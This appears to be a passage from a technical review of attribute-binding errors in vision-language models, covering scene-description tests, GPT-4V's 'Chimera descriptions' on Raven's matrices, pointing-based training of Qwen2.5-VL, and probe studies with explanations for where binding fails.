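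The scene-description test bears more directly on binding. The models listed the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues varied the number of triplets, in which one object shares its colour with a second and its shape with a third, by drawing from larger or smaller sets of colours and shapes. If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets is

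Σᵢ *a*ᵢ × *b*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the number of other objects with object *i*'s colour and *b*ᵢ is the number with its shape. Twelve objects that share no attributes have no triplets. Twelve objects that use every combination of three colours and four shapes have 12 × 3 × 2 = 72.

The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets, as did four image generators that drew scenes from descriptions. Confusion between objects would produce this pattern, but the score counts every difference between the model's list and the true one, including omitted objects and misnamed colours.

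The number of triplets is also only a rough guide to the risk of a visible binding error. If a model mixes up the objects in a triplet, it may report a combination that belongs to another object in the scene, so the answer looks correct. In the scene with 72 triplets, every such combination is present. A more direct measure would count the reported objects whose colour and shape both occur in the scene but never together.

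### Figures that borrow from their neighbours

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We from Intelligent Visual Deductive Reasoning?*, found a similar error when they asked GPT-4V to describe each cell of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one figure is missing from a three-by-three grid. The model sometimes combined parts of different cells into what the researchers call "Chimera descriptions". In one grid, it reported a triangle with an X inside, apparently taking the X from the cell next to the triangle.

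GPT-4V may instead have copied that X from its own earlier text. It had just described a square and a circle that each had an X inside, and Zhang and colleagues also found that it tends to repeat its earlier descriptions.

They then gave GPT-4V each cell as a separate image along with the full grid. Its descriptions became more accurate, and its score on 60 puzzles from the RAVEN dataset rose from 7.4% to 21.2%. Guessing among the eight options gives 12.5%. With 60 puzzles, the margin of error on the higher score is about 10 points, so the model still solved few puzzles, if any, by reasoning.

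Campbell and colleagues got clearer results by splitting their own puzzles, with one pair of objects per image.

| Model | All attributes, one image | All attributes, separate images | One attribute, one image | One attribute, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 85% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 86% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 83% |

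Splitting the image helped most of the models that had room to improve. It removes the neighbouring objects, but it may also give each object more patches if the model enlarges small images. Keeping the image at full size and blanking out everything except one pair would remove the neighbours without changing the resolution.

### Which failures persist

Some of these tasks, such as finding a uniquely coloured target, were already easy for the best models of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reported the attributes of six objects without error. Crowded scenes are still difficult for smaller open models.

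*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* tested whether training could fix this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One version learned to answer search questions directly, and another learned to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. Both were nearly perfect on scenes with a single target, but only the second stayed accurate with more targets, even though extra targets should make the task easier.

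The direct version may have learned to count the objects with the target's colour and the objects with its shape. Each training scene had 50 objects, and every distractor shared one attribute with the target, so the two counts add up to 50 without a target and 51 with one. With 30 targets they add up to 80, which a rule fitted to the training scenes might not handle.

Counting objects gave a similar result. Both versions were trained on scenes with up to ten objects. On scenes with more objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the pointing version still did well with up to 15. Both versions struggled to count objects in photographs, even for numbers they had seen in training.

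Photographs with several objects of the same kind pose a further problem, which *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* does not isolate. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such photographs. The benchmark counts a wrong answer about one person's shirt colour as a binding error if someone else in the photograph is wearing the colour the model gave. Random errors will sometimes meet this criterion too. If there are ten possible colours and the other people wear three of the nine wrong ones, a random wrong answer matches one of them a third of the time, so the measured rate needs comparing with this baseline.

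All the scores above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how often the strongest models of late 2026 make these errors.

### Comparing answers with probes

Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP on PUG:SPARE and found that probes on it were 95% accurate, while CLIP itself chose the correct caption 50% of the time. If both tests used the same scenes, the probe must have been right and CLIP wrong on at least 45% of them.

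A model can also outperform the probes used to decode its bindings. The language model Tulu-2-13b answered questions about short English stories more accurately than Feng and colleagues' probes decoded the stories, so it could evidently retrieve pairings that the probes missed.

When a probe does better than the model's answers, there are at least three possible explanations. One is that the image and the text both encode the pairing, but in forms that don't match. This explanation fits CLIP's results on synthetic scenes, where a linear map between frozen vectors corrects most of the failure. But on ARO's attribution test, a map trained on COCO photographs raises accuracy only from 63% to 69%, and retraining all of CLIP's weights gives 71%. Misalignment therefore seems to explain less of the failure on photographs, although training on a different dataset may also limit the gain.

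A second possibility is that the encoder encodes the pairing but loses it when it summarises the image. Huang and colleagues found nearly all the binding information in DINOv2's patch tokens and less than half in its summary vector. This loss can't fully explain why LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL do badly in visual search, because both pass patch tokens to the language model.

The third explanation is that the pairing reaches the language model but doesn't determine the answer. Gemini's perfect lists and weaker single answers fit this. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* also traces binding errors to failures in the location-based scheme that vision-language models use to track objects.

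Competition between similar objects could cause such failures. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that similarity between a model's vectors for different colours and shapes accounts for systematic errors in visual search. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Qwen2.5-VL's vectors for 16 coloured letters match a pattern in which vectors overlap when objects share an attribute (correlation 0.93) better than one in which each combination has an unrelated vector (0.63). But each image contained only one letter, so the comparison can't show whether the model keeps colours paired with the right letters in a crowded scene.

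The success of pointing is also inconclusive, because the training updated all of Qwen2.5-VL's weights. It may have changed how the model encodes images as well as how it uses those encodings. Repeating the training with the image encoder frozen would separate these effects.

A more direct approach is to collect the swap pairs that a model answers wrongly and probe for the attribute-object pairing at each stage of processing. The probe's average accuracy over all scenes can't locate the failure, because the probe may succeed mainly on scenes that the model also gets right.

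| Explanation | Where probes find the pairing when the answer is wrong | What should repair the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched image and text | In the image vector and the text vector separately | A fixed map between them, with both encoders frozen |
| Lossy summary | In the patch tokens but not in the summary vector | Giving the later layers all the patch tokens |
| Unused information | In the language model's layers, before it answers | Training only the language model, or having it go through the objects one at a time |

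If probes find the pairing in the language model, a researcher can swap this encoded pairing and repeat the question. If the answer stays the same, the model probably isn't using that record of the pairing, though it may have another. If the answer changes, the model does use it, and the original error must arise in how the model combines that record with the question or other signals.
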